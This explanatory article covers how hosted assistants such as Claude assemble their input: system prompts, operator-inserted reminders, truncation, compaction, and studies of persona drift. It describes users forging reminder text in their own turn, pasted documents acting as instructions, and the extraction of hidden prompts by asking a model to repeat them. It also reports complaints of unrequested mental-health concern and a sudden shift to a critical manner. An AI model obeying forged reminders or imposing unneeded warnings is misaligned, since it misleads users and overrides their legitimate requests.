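# Inserted reminders, truncation and context compaction in hosted AI assistants

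## What the model receives in a long conversation

A hosted AI assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude.ai or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a language model that a company runs on its own servers and offers to the public through an app. That company, the operator, decides what text the model receives before each reply. In a short conversation, the model receives roughly what the user can see, plus some standing instructions. In a long one, the operator may insert text the user never typed, drop early messages, or replace them with a summary, often without telling the user. Users may therefore rely on an instruction from an hour earlier that the model no longer receives. Researchers studying whether an assistant's character changes over a long conversation may also miss part of the cause, because it may not appear in the record they can read.

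Operators have this freedom because the model keeps no memory between replies. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a chat does not change them. Each time the user sends a message, the product assembles the whole input from scratch. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise explains that developers send the full history every time they use its API, the interface through which a program sends text directly to a model. Both companies now offer to store the history on their own servers, which saves developers some work, but the model still has to process the old turns, and OpenAI still bills for them as input on every request.

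The conversation history is only text in the request. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier "assistant" messages themselves instead of using Claude's actual replies. The model has no separate record to check these messages against.

The input also has a size limit, measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle for one reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that everything counts toward it, including instructions, tool descriptions, every message and file, and the reply itself. Anthropic's recent models have windows of a million tokens, and its *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. The window can be smaller in the chat app than through the API. Claude Opus 4.8,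 for instance, has a million tokens through the API and 500,000 in the app. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the input grows, which gives operators a reason to trim it well before the limit.

### How a product puts the input together

On Anthropic's API, the tool definitions come first. They describe the functions the model may call, such as searching the web or creating a file. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Simon Willison (2026) listed 23 tools in the Claude app, including ones for weather, recipes and sports data.

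The system prompt comes next and contains the operator's instructions, placed before the first message. Anthropic is unusually open about this text, publishing one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It acknowledges in *System prompts* that other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text. The model answered that further blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on. A model's report about its own input is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* states that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, never see the system prompt.

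The earlier turns come next, oldest first, followed by the user's new message. Text that the operator inserts partway through a chat usually goes at the end. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *System Prompts* page mentions a reminder for long conversations that Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message.

Each message has a role, a label that marks where the text supposedly comes from. "System" marks the operator, "user" the person typing, and "assistant" the model. OpenAI gives system instructions precedence over the user's when they conflict, and its API presumes that the model wrote anything labeled "assistant". Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* also gives system instructions precedence over the user's, and later system messages precedence over earlier ones. The placement of a reminder therefore matters as well as its wording. It has the operator's authority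 in a system message, but the same sentence is labeled as the user's if it is added to the end of a user message.

Inserting text at the end also saves computation, because it leaves the earlier text unchanged and the servers can reuse their work on it. Without some shortcut, they would have to process turns 1 to 39 again to answer turn 40, and total work would grow with the square of the conversation's length. Prompt caching avoids most of this by storing the processed form of the input's beginning and reusing it if the next request starts with exactly the same text. InfoQ (2026), describing OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that caching makes the growth linear, and that a bug which listed the tools in an inconsistent order removed this benefit.

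The cache matches input from the start, so an edit invalidates it for everything after that point. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $5 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read back. At those prices, reading back a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents. Changing a word near the top of the system prompt means writing nearly all of it again, for about 50 cents, whereas adding a 200-token reminder at the end costs an extra tenth of a cent. Anthropic presumably does not pay list prices for its own apps, but caching should save the same computation there. By default the cached copy expires after five minutes without use, and after that an edit at the top costs no more than leaving the text alone.

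### The visible transcript and the effective context

The visible transcript is the conversation as the user sees it on screen. The effective context is everything the model receives for one reply, including text the user cannot see. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write a model's input as the output of an assembly function, which takes in components such as instructions, tools, memory and the user's request and must keep the result within a length limit. For a chat product this reduces to

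E = A(V, O)

where E is the effective context, V the visible transcript up to and including the new message, O the operator's hidden choices at that moment, and A the procedure that combines them. The model produces its reply from E alone. Two chats that look identical on screen can therefore have different effective contexts, and a single chat can change its effective context overnight because the operator has updated the app.

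Three operations separate E from V: adding, removing and rewriting.

Besides the conversation itself, the model receives the system prompt, the tool definitions and any reminders. Some of these additions last for only one reply. Anthropic has a beta setting that removes a system message from the model's input as soon as the next user message arrives, so the input for reply 20 may contain a sentence that is missing from the input for reply 21.

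Truncation removes material from a conversation without summarizing it. According to Anthropic, chat interfaces such as Claude.ai can drop the oldest material first. The API can also make hidden changes. With some older Claude models, it strips the reasoning that the model wrote before its earlier replies, and with two models it inserts running notes on how many tokens remain.

Rewriting mostly means compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes this as replacing older turns with a summary that Claude writes. The Claude app does this on paid plans when a chat nears the limit and the user has code execution switched on. The full history stays available, and the only sign of compaction may be a notice that Claude is, in Anthropic's words, "organizing its thoughts". OpenAI's API returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that OpenAI does not intend people to read, so even a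 developer who logs every request cannot tell what was kept.

This scheme doesn't cover one hidden change. Anthropic redirects some queries from its Fable models to Claude Opus 5 as a safeguard, so the model changes too.

### A chat of 40 turns

Suppose a woman is revising a memoir with an invented assistant that uses all three operations, though a real product might use fewer. Its tool definitions and system prompt take up 8,000 tokens in total. Each user message is 100 tokens and each reply is 500. The input limit is 22,000 tokens.

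In turn 2 she asks the assistant to talk like a grumpy newspaper editor and to ask before it cuts any paragraph. The second request is a side constraint, a standing instruction about how a task may be done. The assistant follows both requests for twelve turns.

At turn 15 the product starts following her newest message with a 300-token reminder to use a neutral, professional tone, and the replies become less warm. At turn 24 the input would exceed the limit, so the product drops the oldest turn, and it drops another with each new message. By turn 25 the model no longer receives her instructions from turn 2. A few turns later it cuts a paragraph without asking. When she scrolls up, she can still see the request on her screen.

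At turn 36 another rule takes effect. The product keeps the last ten turns word for word and replaces the older ones it still holds, turns 14 to 25, with a 400-token summary. The summary lists the chapters she has revised. It cannot include the grumpy editor's instructions, because turn 2 had already dropped out of the context when the model wrote the summary.

| Turn | On her screen | Tokens on screen | What the model receives | Tokens received |
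|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her first message | 100 | Tools, system prompt, her message | 8,100 |
| 15 | 14 turns and her new message | 8,500 | Tools, system prompt, the same 14 turns, her message, the reminder | 16,800 |
| 25 | 24 turns and her new message | 14,500 | Tools, system prompt, turns 3 to 24, her message, the reminder | 21,600 |
| 40 | 39 turns and her new message | 23,500 | Tools, system prompt, a summary of turns 14 to 25, turns 26 to 39, her message, the reminder | 17,200 |

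At turn 40, a little over half of what the model receives is text the user has never seen, and 15,000 of the 23,500 tokens on her screen no longer reach the model in their original wording.

### Persona drift and the changed input

Someone who read only her transcript would probably say that the assistant's persona had drifted. Persona drift is a change in an assistant's manner or self-presentation over a conversation, measured against a stated baseline. Published definitions differ in how much they assume. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a progressive divergence from the assigned role, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a gradual move away from the personality that the provider specified. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) count any change in the observable style of the replies relative to matched reference contexts,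 without assuming that anything inside the model has shifted. Their definition is safer here because it leaves the cause open.

The visible transcript can mislead a researcher about why a model's behaviour changed. The weights stay fixed during a chat, so, apart from chance variation between replies, any change in a given model's behaviour must come from a change in E. The claim that a model tends to slide out of character as the conversation grows attributes the change to V, but O may have changed as well. A researcher who has only the transcript sees V grow while the replies change, and will naturally assume that V is the cause. That is sometimes correct. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift inside open models in simulated conversations, with the most drift in therapy-like and philosophical ones. To find out whether V is the cause in a given case, the researcher has to hold O constant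 or record E.

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user over the chat service Discord, answered a greeting by treating Paul as somebody else and denying that it could send messages there. It had previously received a series of automated "heartbeat" messages, which were scheduled prompts to check for things to do. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected that these repeated automated exchanges had displaced the persona. That explanation fit the transcript, but replay tests did not support it. With the persona kept in the system prompt, 46 probes produced no failures, even when the incident was repeated word for word.

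The fault lay in the software around the model, which included the persona in the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a logged test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. Fraile Navarro then deliberately compared sessions with and without the persona re-sent on every turn. None of the 20 sessions with it failed, while 37 of the 40 without it did. Going from one heartbeat to fifteen made failure no more likely. The delivery software also hid signs of failure. It would have suppressed 9 of the 37 failed replies entirely and removed a telltale acknowledgement code from 19 others before the user saw them.

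However, the missing text was not a sufficient cause. The persona held in all 20 sessions when the gap came after a conversation with a human that was rich in Paul's character, instead of after a heartbeat. So V and O acted together, at least for this model on this software stack, but only V was visible in the transcript.

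## Reminders inserted into the conversation

Paul lost its persona because software left text out of the model's input. Operators also add text partway through a conversation, either to repeat an earlier instruction or to introduce a new one. Such a reminder can change an assistant's manner from one reply to the next, and the visible transcript doesn't show why. Its effect should depend on what triggers it, where it goes, how much authority it carries and how long it stays in the input.

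### How an operator inserts an instruction

Developers who build products on Claude can append a system message partway through a conversation, and their software controls when this happens. Anthropic's examples of triggers include files changing on disk, a user switching automatic approval on or off, and a token budget running low. Other messages depend on time, such as a reminder during a long task that "the user hasn't heard from you in a while". Anthropic also lists changing the policy or persona mid-session as a use, so a user who notices a change of character may be seeing a change the operator intended.

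Some reminders are repeated during a conversation. When an operator gives the model standing permission to do something expensive, such as launching a team of agents, Anthropic suggests a system message when the mode begins, a short refresher every several turns and a notice when the mode ends. A system message can also withdraw a tool or offer a new one. In a beta version, it can change the effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a reply. If the level is lowered, a user who notices only that the answers are less thorough might well blame the length of the chat.

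The message must come directly after a user message or tool results, and directly before the model's next reply. With few exceptions, the API rejects it anywhere else.

Since later system messages take precedence, an inserted one can override both the operator's opening prompt and the user's requests. If the opening prompt asks for playful replies, the user asks for more jokes at turn 2, and the operator inserts "be formal" at turn 30, the replies should be formal from then on under these rules.

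This authority has limits because it comes from training. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they arrive in a system message. It therefore advises developers to state what has changed and let Claude act on it, rather than give a command like "ignore what the user said", which works less well. Two of its smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, can ignore a system message that comes right after a tool's results, because Anthropic trained them to distrust instructions hidden in such results and the system message can look like one. Anthropic also warns developers never to paste web pages or retrieved documents into a system message, because Claude would treat their contents as coming from the operator.

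By default, an inserted system message stays in place, and the model receives it again before every later reply. A beta setting introduced in August 2026 withdraws a message once the next user message arrives. Anthropic calls such a message turn-scoped. A batch of tool results counts as a user message, so on a long task with many tool calls, a turn-scoped reminder may last for only one step. A developer who wants the reminder to persist has to append a new copy after each batch, and the model then receives only the newest copy. Expired messages remain in the list that the developer sends with each request, but cost nothing.

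Anthropic tells developers to leave expired reminders in place and resend them exactly as they were. Deleting a reminder changes the earlier text, which wastes the cached work. On Anthropic's newest models, it also invalidates the reasoning that the model recorded in later turns, because the API checks that everything before that reasoning is unchanged.

This can mislead anyone studying the logs. A turn-scoped reminder from turn 15 still appears in the request for turn 40, although the model stopped receiving it after turn 15. A researcher has to check each message's expiry setting to work out what the model's input contained.

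The reminder may also have some influence after its text is gone. Suppose the assistant in the memoir example is told to be neutral and professional only once, at turn 15, in a turn-scoped message. By turn 16 the instruction has left the input, but the stiff reply it produced is still there, directly above the woman's next message, and the model may continue in the same style.

### The six reminders in the Claude app

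The published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own app, dated April 16, 2026, names six reminders the model might receive: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. According to Anthropic, a reminder may be triggered by a classifier responding to what the person wrote, or by other conditions the prompt doesn't specify. A classifier is a program, often a small model, that sorts messages into categories such as harmless and suspicious.

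The prompt does not include the wording of the six reminders or the thresholds for sending them. Judging by their names, a cyber_warning presumably follows a message that looks like a request for help with hacking, and an ip_reminder follows one that touches on copyright. The long_conversation_reminder presumably depends on length, although Anthropic does not specify whether length is measured in messages, tokens or something else. The stated purpose of this reminder is to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations.

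Even a reminder that has nothing to do with length will turn up more often in long chats. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless messages, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance of at least one false alarm in n messages is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each message had an independent 1% chance of triggering a reminder by mistake, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 33% after 40 messages and 63% after 100. In practice false alarms probably cluster in chats on certain subjects, so more of the other chats would have none.

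The effect of false alarms on the assistant's behaviour depends on how long each reminder stays in the conversation. If a reminder lasts for one turn, 1% of replies are written with a false alarm in the model's input, whether early or late in the chat. If reminders remain in the history, that share rises from 1% at the first message to 33% at the fortieth. Averaged over many chats, the assistant would then seem to grow gradually more cautious, even though each affected chat had changed abruptly at a single message.

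Anthropic has not published how long the app's reminders stay in the input. The table compares what is known about the long_conversation_reminder with the two kinds of system message developers can use.

| | Ordinary system message (API) | Turn-scoped system message (API) | long_conversation_reminder (Claude app) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whatever the developer's software detects | Whatever the developer's software detects | Unpublished, presumably length |
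| Placement | Separate message after the user's | Separate message after the user's | End of the user's own message |
| Basis of authority | System role | System role | The system prompt vouches for it |
| Duration | All later replies | Until the next user message or tool results | Unpublished |

### Telling a real reminder from an imitation

The long_conversation_reminder comes at the end of the user's message, so it carries the user's label, and a user could type the same text. The model therefore needs a reason to follow the genuine reminder and a way to avoid mistaking a copy for it.

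The system prompt names the reminder, explains that Anthropic adds it, and tells Claude to follow it where relevant and otherwise continue normally. The reminder's authority therefore comes from an operator's instruction much earlier in the input. The prompt also says that Anthropic will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values. Because users can add their own tagged text, even text that claims to come from Anthropic, the prompt tells Claude to be cautious if such text pushes it to act against its values.

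Under this rule, Claude judges a reminder by what it asks for, without establishing who wrote it. Claude would reject a forged reminder saying it may now explain how to build a bomb, but it could accept one telling it to be curt, to doubt everything the user claims or to look for signs of mania, because a genuine reminder might ask for the same things. A user might cause this by accident by pasting in a long document that ends with such a passage. The rule makes sense as a security measure, since a chatbot that is too careful generally does less damage than one that has dropped its safeguards.

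It does little to protect a user's style preferences, though. If a user has asked for a grumpy editor and Claude receives a genuine reminder to role-play less, the reminder neither loosens a restriction nor obviously conflicts with Claude's values. Only the clause about relevance supports the user's request, and Claude has to judge relevance again each time.

Anthropic has since changed the warning slightly. In the April prompt, it asked Claude to be cautious with tags in the user's turn "if" they encouraged Claude to act against its values. In the September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, it asks for caution with tags in the user's turn generally, "especially if" they encourage this. Read literally, the newer wording means Claude should be wary of all tagged text in the user's turn, including Anthropic's own reminder.

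For some models, there may have been no better place for the reminder than the user's message. Opus 4.7 is not on the list of models that accept system messages partway through a conversation on the API. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are on the list, but their prompts still describe a reminder attached to the user's message. For these models, a separate system message would remove most of the ambiguity about who wrote the reminder, at least if the app can use the feature Anthropic offers developers. When developers pass on a user's words to Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 during a task, Anthropic tells them never to put a notice in the same block of text. The app may follow this advice too, because one message can contain several blocks. If the boundary between the reminder and the user's words is unclear, the model may respond to the reminder as though the user had written it.

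### The wording that users copied

Users have posted what they say is the text of the long_conversation_reminder. The description below is based on one unverified copy, a little over 500 words long. The app doesn't display the reminder, so the user who posted it presumably got Claude to repeat it, and a model asked to repeat hidden text can paraphrase it or make it up. The copy may also differ from what Anthropic sends now.

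The reminder begins with the user's wellbeing, telling Claude not to encourage addiction, unhealthy eating or harsh self-criticism. It then tells Claude not to open a reply by praising the question, to avoid emojis unless the user asks for them or has just used one, and to avoid describing actions between asterisks, a habit from online role-play, unless the user specifically asks.

The longest passage, about 160 words, concerns theories. Claude should examine the user's claims critically, point out errors or missing evidence, and not agree merely to be polite. It may discuss symbolic ideas, such as those in religious texts or psychoanalysis, but should make clear that they are not literal claims. Its criticism should be kind and presented as its own opinion.

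Claude should look out for signs that the user is unknowingly experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of contact with reality, even if the conversation began harmlessly. If it notices any, it should raise its concerns openly and may suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. Under the last two passages, Claude should give honest feedback on personal matters and break character if a long role-play seems to be confusing the user about what Claude is.

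Parts of the copy closely match prompts that Anthropic has published. The sentences on emojis and asterisks are identical to those in the January 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic published in English on a Spanish-language page, *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). The opening on wellbeing differs by only a few words. These matches make it more likely that the copy is genuine or nearly so, although a forger could have worked from the public prompts.

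The passages on flattery, theories, personal feedback and role-play have no close equivalent in that Opus 4.5 prompt, and they make up about three fifths of the copied text. If Anthropic sent this version to Opus 4.5, most of it was new instruction, and "reminder" is a misleading name. The copy may instead date from an earlier model whose system prompt contained those passages, in which case it was repeating them. This matters for claims about drift, because a model that becomes more critical after a true reminder is returning to the behaviour its operator asked for at the start. If the text is new, the model is responding to a change in the operator's instructions during the conversation.

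The length of the text matters too. A user's 20-word message would be followed by about 520 words from Anthropic, most of them about criticism, honesty and mental health. If the app attached a copy to every message beyond some threshold and kept the old copies, 25 copies would total roughly 17,000 tokens. That is a small part of a window of hundreds of thousands of tokens, but it could be more text than the user had typed in the whole conversation.

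### When the reminder appeared and how it changed

The Opus 4.5 page is the best public evidence of the reminder's age, because it marks in bold whatever changed between dated versions. In the January 18, 2026 version, the reminder's name and the sentence explaining that it helps Claude remember its instructions are in bold. The next two sentences, which say that Anthropic adds the reminder to the end of the person's message and that Claude should follow it when relevant, are not in bold, so they must have been in the previous version, dated November 24, 2025. They were presumably part of a differently worded description of the same kind of reminder. Anthropic was evidently prepared to add text to users' messages by late November 2025, and it may have begun earlier.

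The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 kept the January wording. By September, in the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic had shortened the passage without changing the six reminder names. It also stated the condition more bluntly, saying that a reminder may follow when "a classifier fires or another condition is met". Anthropic also applied the new wording to older models. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that also gives the prompt in English, has a version dated November 9 with the same six reminders in the shorter form. A comparison of Opus 4.7 in April and November therefore involves two different system prompts.

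The prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is also dated November 9 and again lists all six reminders. It names Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the latest models, so Anthropic revised it after both existed and kept the reminders. The prompts for those two models probably mention the long_conversation_reminder too, but this is an unconfirmed inference from the neighbouring models. A mention shows only that Anthropic may send the reminder, and the prompts include no figures on how often it does.

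The surrounding rules, especially those on mental health, have changed more than the passage about the reminder. The January prompt for Opus 4.5 already told Claude to watch for signs of mania or psychosis, but added that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality. The text users copied lacks that qualification. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 tells the model to avoid claims about anyone's mental state, including the user's, and not to name a diagnosis that the person hasn't mentioned. If the model becomes concerned, it should say so kindly without "recounting or auditing the conversation". The November prompt for Opus 5 also warns against diagnosing people and auditing the conversation, but the Opus 4.7 prompt from the same day contains neither rule.

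The same reminder would probably affect these models differently. For Opus 4.7, an instruction to watch for psychosis largely repeats the system prompt. Fable 5.1's prompt pairs the same instruction with a rule against speculating about the user's state of mind, so a reminder that repeated only the instruction would emphasize it over the rule. Reminders about small matters of style would also vary in effect, since Opus 4.7's November prompt still has a rule about emojis, whereas the section on tone in the Opus 5 prompt doesn't mention them. Anthropic tells Opus 5 that users can switch models in the middle of a chat, so more than one set of rules may apply during a single conversation.

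### The dispute over the long_conversation_reminder

Users have complained in particular that an assistant that had been warm and playful for an hour suddenly becomes formal and critical. They have also complained about unrequested concern for their mental health, sometimes in response to fiction, philosophy or an ambitious idea. These anecdotes don't show how common either effect is, because people whose chats continued normally had little reason to post about them.

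The copied text would explain both complaints fairly well. It includes instructions to drop praise, emojis and acted-out gestures, which are much of what makes a chatbot seem friendly. The published system prompts include a request for a warm tone, but the copied text does not. Its instructions for Claude to be kind when criticising an idea and compassionate when giving feedback are part of a request for criticism. The passage on theories also comes directly before the one on psychosis, so a user with an unusual theory about consciousness naturally falls under the first and could easily seem to fall under the second.

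One argument for reminders is that recall declines as the input grows. A rule that worked at turn 3 may have less effect at turn 80, when tens of thousands of tokens separate it from the newest message. Some dangers also emerge slowly, and in the Opus 4.5 prompt Anthropic asks Claude to remain vigilant for problems that only become clear as a conversation develops. A single message about a grand discovery is harmless, but fifty turns in which the assistant agrees with each further step may help someone lose touch with reality. By then the input contains fifty agreeable replies from the assistant, which a new instruction at the end might counteract.

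The sentence about remembering instructions is the fullest defence Anthropic has published of the reminder in its prompts, but its safety reports contain evidence that operator text can make its models safer. In tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt, in both single exchanges and conversations of several turns. It also found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the app's system prompt largely fixed this and weaknesses in child safety. Operators have good reason to want this kind of control because changing a prompt is much quicker than retraining a model.

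Both findings concern standing instructions the model receives from the first message. They support the idea that operator text works in general, but they do not show that adding 500 words at turn 60 works better than adding nothing, or that it does so without making ordinary conversations worse.

The main disagreement is over the trigger. If length alone sets off the reminder, a novelist on message 80 receives the same text as someone whose delusions have been growing for 80 messages. Suppose one long chat in a thousand involves a user in serious difficulty. The reminder then reaches 999 people who don't need it for every one who might. That could still be worthwhile if the 999 notice only fewer compliments and the one gets help, but not if many of the 999 are told that they sound unwell. Anthropic could measure both rates but has published neither. If a classifier triggered the reminder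 when it detected signs of distress, fewer people would receive it unnecessarily, but some who needed help would be missed.

Secrecy makes the complaint stronger, because a user who doesn't know that the operator has added text will reasonably conclude that Claude has changed its opinion of them. Telling the user about a cyber_warning might help an attacker find wording that avoids it, but there seems to be less to gain from learning that a chat had become long enough for Claude to receive its instructions again. A one-line notice would keep whatever safety benefit the reminder has and remove much of the confusion. Some of Anthropic's later rules, such as the ones against unprompted diagnosis and against auditing the conversation, address behaviour similar to what users complained about. Anthropic doesn't give its reasons for these rules, so it is unclear whether the complaints influenced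 them.

### What the published prompts leave out

Without Anthropic's published prompts, outsiders would have to rely only on users' copies. But the company publishes just one version of each current model's core prompt, and the public history of that version can mislead readers. Willison, a programmer who tracks changes to these prompts, found an example in September 2026. The published prompt for Fable 5 had told the model that it could end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, but the prompt for Fable 5.1 omitted this. A reader comparing the two would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had dropped the rule.

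Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, and the model described a more detailed rule. It would first try several times to redirect an abusive user, then warn them that the chat might end, and only then end it. It would also end a chat if the user asked, after checking that they understood this was permanent. The model traced this rule to a block outside the core prompt, and Willison concluded that crucial portions of the system prompt remain unpublished. The detail of the answer makes it less likely that the model invented it entirely. However, Willison used an OpenAI model to summarize the changes to Claude's prompts, in case the prompts influenced Claude's opinion of them.

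Similarly, if a future prompt stopped listing the long_conversation_reminder, Anthropic might have abolished it or might only have moved the explanation to an unpublished block. The core prompt has dated versions, but the reminders' wording has no public history, so the published record would not show it if Anthropic changed the text. Willison also notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its app for office work.

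Willison (2026) observed in April that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. OpenAI and Google have no public list of reminders like Anthropic's, but they may well insert comparable text into ChatGPT and Gemini, since any operator of a long-running chatbot has the same reasons to do so. Anthropic's practice is easier to criticise partly because some of it is visible.

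A notice that an app shows its user differs from a reminder to the model. A pop-up suggesting a break after two hours need not enter the model's input. If it doesn't, it should not affect the reply unless the user mentions it. The Claude app's message that it is "organizing its thoughts" is also meant for the user. By contrast, only the model receives the long_conversation_reminder.

Some information reaches the user only through the model. When Anthropic's safeguards redirect a question from a Fable model to Opus 5, Opus 5's system prompt explains that this may have happened and that the user may be confused. It includes a passage from Anthropic's announcement, which says such redirections happen in under 5% of sessions on average, and Claude may quote the passage if the user has questions. The prompt has no similar explanation for a user who asks why the assistant has suddenly become less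 friendly.

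## What reminders do to behaviour in tests

Researchers who assemble the model's input themselves can run the same kind of conversation with and without a reminder, which users of the Claude app can't do. Most of their experiments test whether a reminder can bring a model back to a role or rule it had at the start. Fewer test what happens when the inserted text calls for a different manner, which is what users of the Claude app have complained about.

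### Reminding a model of its persona

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the role of a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend. The student persona had a strong and a moderate version. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire. The total could range from 0 to 54, and a falling total meant that the symptoms were fading from the student's messages.

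The experiment had six conditions of 200 conversations each. One had no reminders, and the other five used three kinds of text. A two-sentence reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. A full-persona reminder repeated the whole description. For the behaviour-specific reminder, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences on which symptoms the student should show more or less.

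The two fixed texts were sent either on a schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, or whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value. The behaviour-specific text was sent only when the total had moved that far. Every reminder had the user role, began with "System:" and stayed in the input for only one reply, much like one of Anthropic's turn-scoped messages.

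| Reminder | Timing | Points per rating, from the second on | Decline slower by | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −2.39 | – | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two sentences | Fixed | −1.86 | 22% | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Two sentences | Triggered | −1.74 | 27% | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Full persona | Fixed | −1.56 | 35% | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Full persona | Triggered | −1.47 | 38% | 26.2 | 12.9 |
| Behaviour-specific | Triggered | −0.32 | 87% | 26.6 | 18.9 |

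Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages compare how fast the score fell from the second rating onwards, which makes the reminders look more effective than the final scores do. With behaviour-specific reminders, the score fell by 7.7 points over the whole conversation, against 19.9 with none. That is a 61% reduction in the total decline, compared with an 87% reduction in the rate of decline. At 0.32 points per rating, the later decline accounts for only 1.6 of the 7.7 points. Most of the rest were presumably lost by the second rating, before any reminder could have an effect.

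A slope also doesn't show whether the persona is still present. The score can't go below zero, so in the conversations without reminders it could have kept falling at the same rate for only about three more ratings. The slope would then have been flat, and a researcher who looked only at slopes would have called the persona stable when it had disappeared.

The score also rose and fell along the way, which the steady slopes don't show. On the fixed schedule, it rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when a full-persona reminder came between them, and fell by 5.2 when none did. Part of that gap comes from the steep early drop, which always counts as an interval without a reminder. But the effect of each reminder does seem to have worn off quickly. The last scheduled reminder came just before the last stretch of conversation that the judges rated, so the final scores probably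 make the fixed schedule look better than it was.

The 87% result needs some caution, because the monitoring model corrected the student on the same 18 symptoms used to score it. The target was also the student's own first score, so if a model imitated ADHD poorly at the start, the corrections would have helped it keep doing so.

### Fixed and triggered timing

In this experiment, reminders triggered by something going wrong did not clearly work better overall than reminders with the same text sent on a fixed schedule. Triggered reminders gave a slope only 0.11 points per rating better, and the uncertainty range included zero. They did better at the fourth and sixth ratings, but those were the points where the fixed schedule had just skipped a reminder.

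The trigger didn't reduce the number of reminders either. The schedule always sent three, while the trigger sent a median of five with the two-sentence text and four with the full persona, out of a possible five. Nearly every conversation drifted, so few could go without a reminder. The trigger also sent reminders only after the student had already changed.

Selective reminders have done better in agent tasks. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a system in which a separate memory agent keeps notes and decides whether to interrupt the working agent and which note to show it. The full system scored an average of 2.8 points higher across task areas than a version that showed the working agent all the notes at every step. This is largely compatible with the persona result, because the memory agent chose the content of its reminders as well as their timing, and the largest gain in the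 persona experiment also came when monitoring determined the content.

The null result on timing probably matters less for a hosted assistant than it first appears. A trigger in the Claude app is attractive mainly because it could spare users a reminder they don't need, and an experiment in which almost every conversation drifts can't measure this.

### Drift as an equilibrium

The zigzag fits a simple model of drift that Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, proposed in October 2025. They compare the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation. At each turn t, the divergence D measures how differently the two models rate the possible next tokens. It is zero if they agree exactly. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.) The divergence then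 changes from turn to turn:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder, if there is one. An equilibrium D* is a level at which the expected change is zero. If g is a straight line, a + bD, then without reminders

D* = −a/b

If a is 3 and b is −0.5, D* is 6. If a single reminder lowers D to 4, D then rises to 5, 5.5 and 5.75 over the next three turns as the effect fades. A reminder that subtracts 2 points every turn lowers the equilibrium from 6 to 2. In this model, an occasional reminder improves behaviour temporarily, and only a repeated one changes the equilibrium.

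Dongre and colleagues tested this partly on simulated customer service, in which a model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. They restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model, OpenAI's o1, rated each of the customer's messages from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the goal, the customer's profile and the conversation.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence without reminders | With reminders | Change | Judge score without reminders | With reminders |
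|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | −7% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | −6% | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | −12% | 2.69 | 3.42 |

These are averages over all turns. A second table in the paper lists a different Qwen model and gives judge scores above 4 and much lower divergences, between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper doesn't reconcile the two tables. Reminders help every model in both, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

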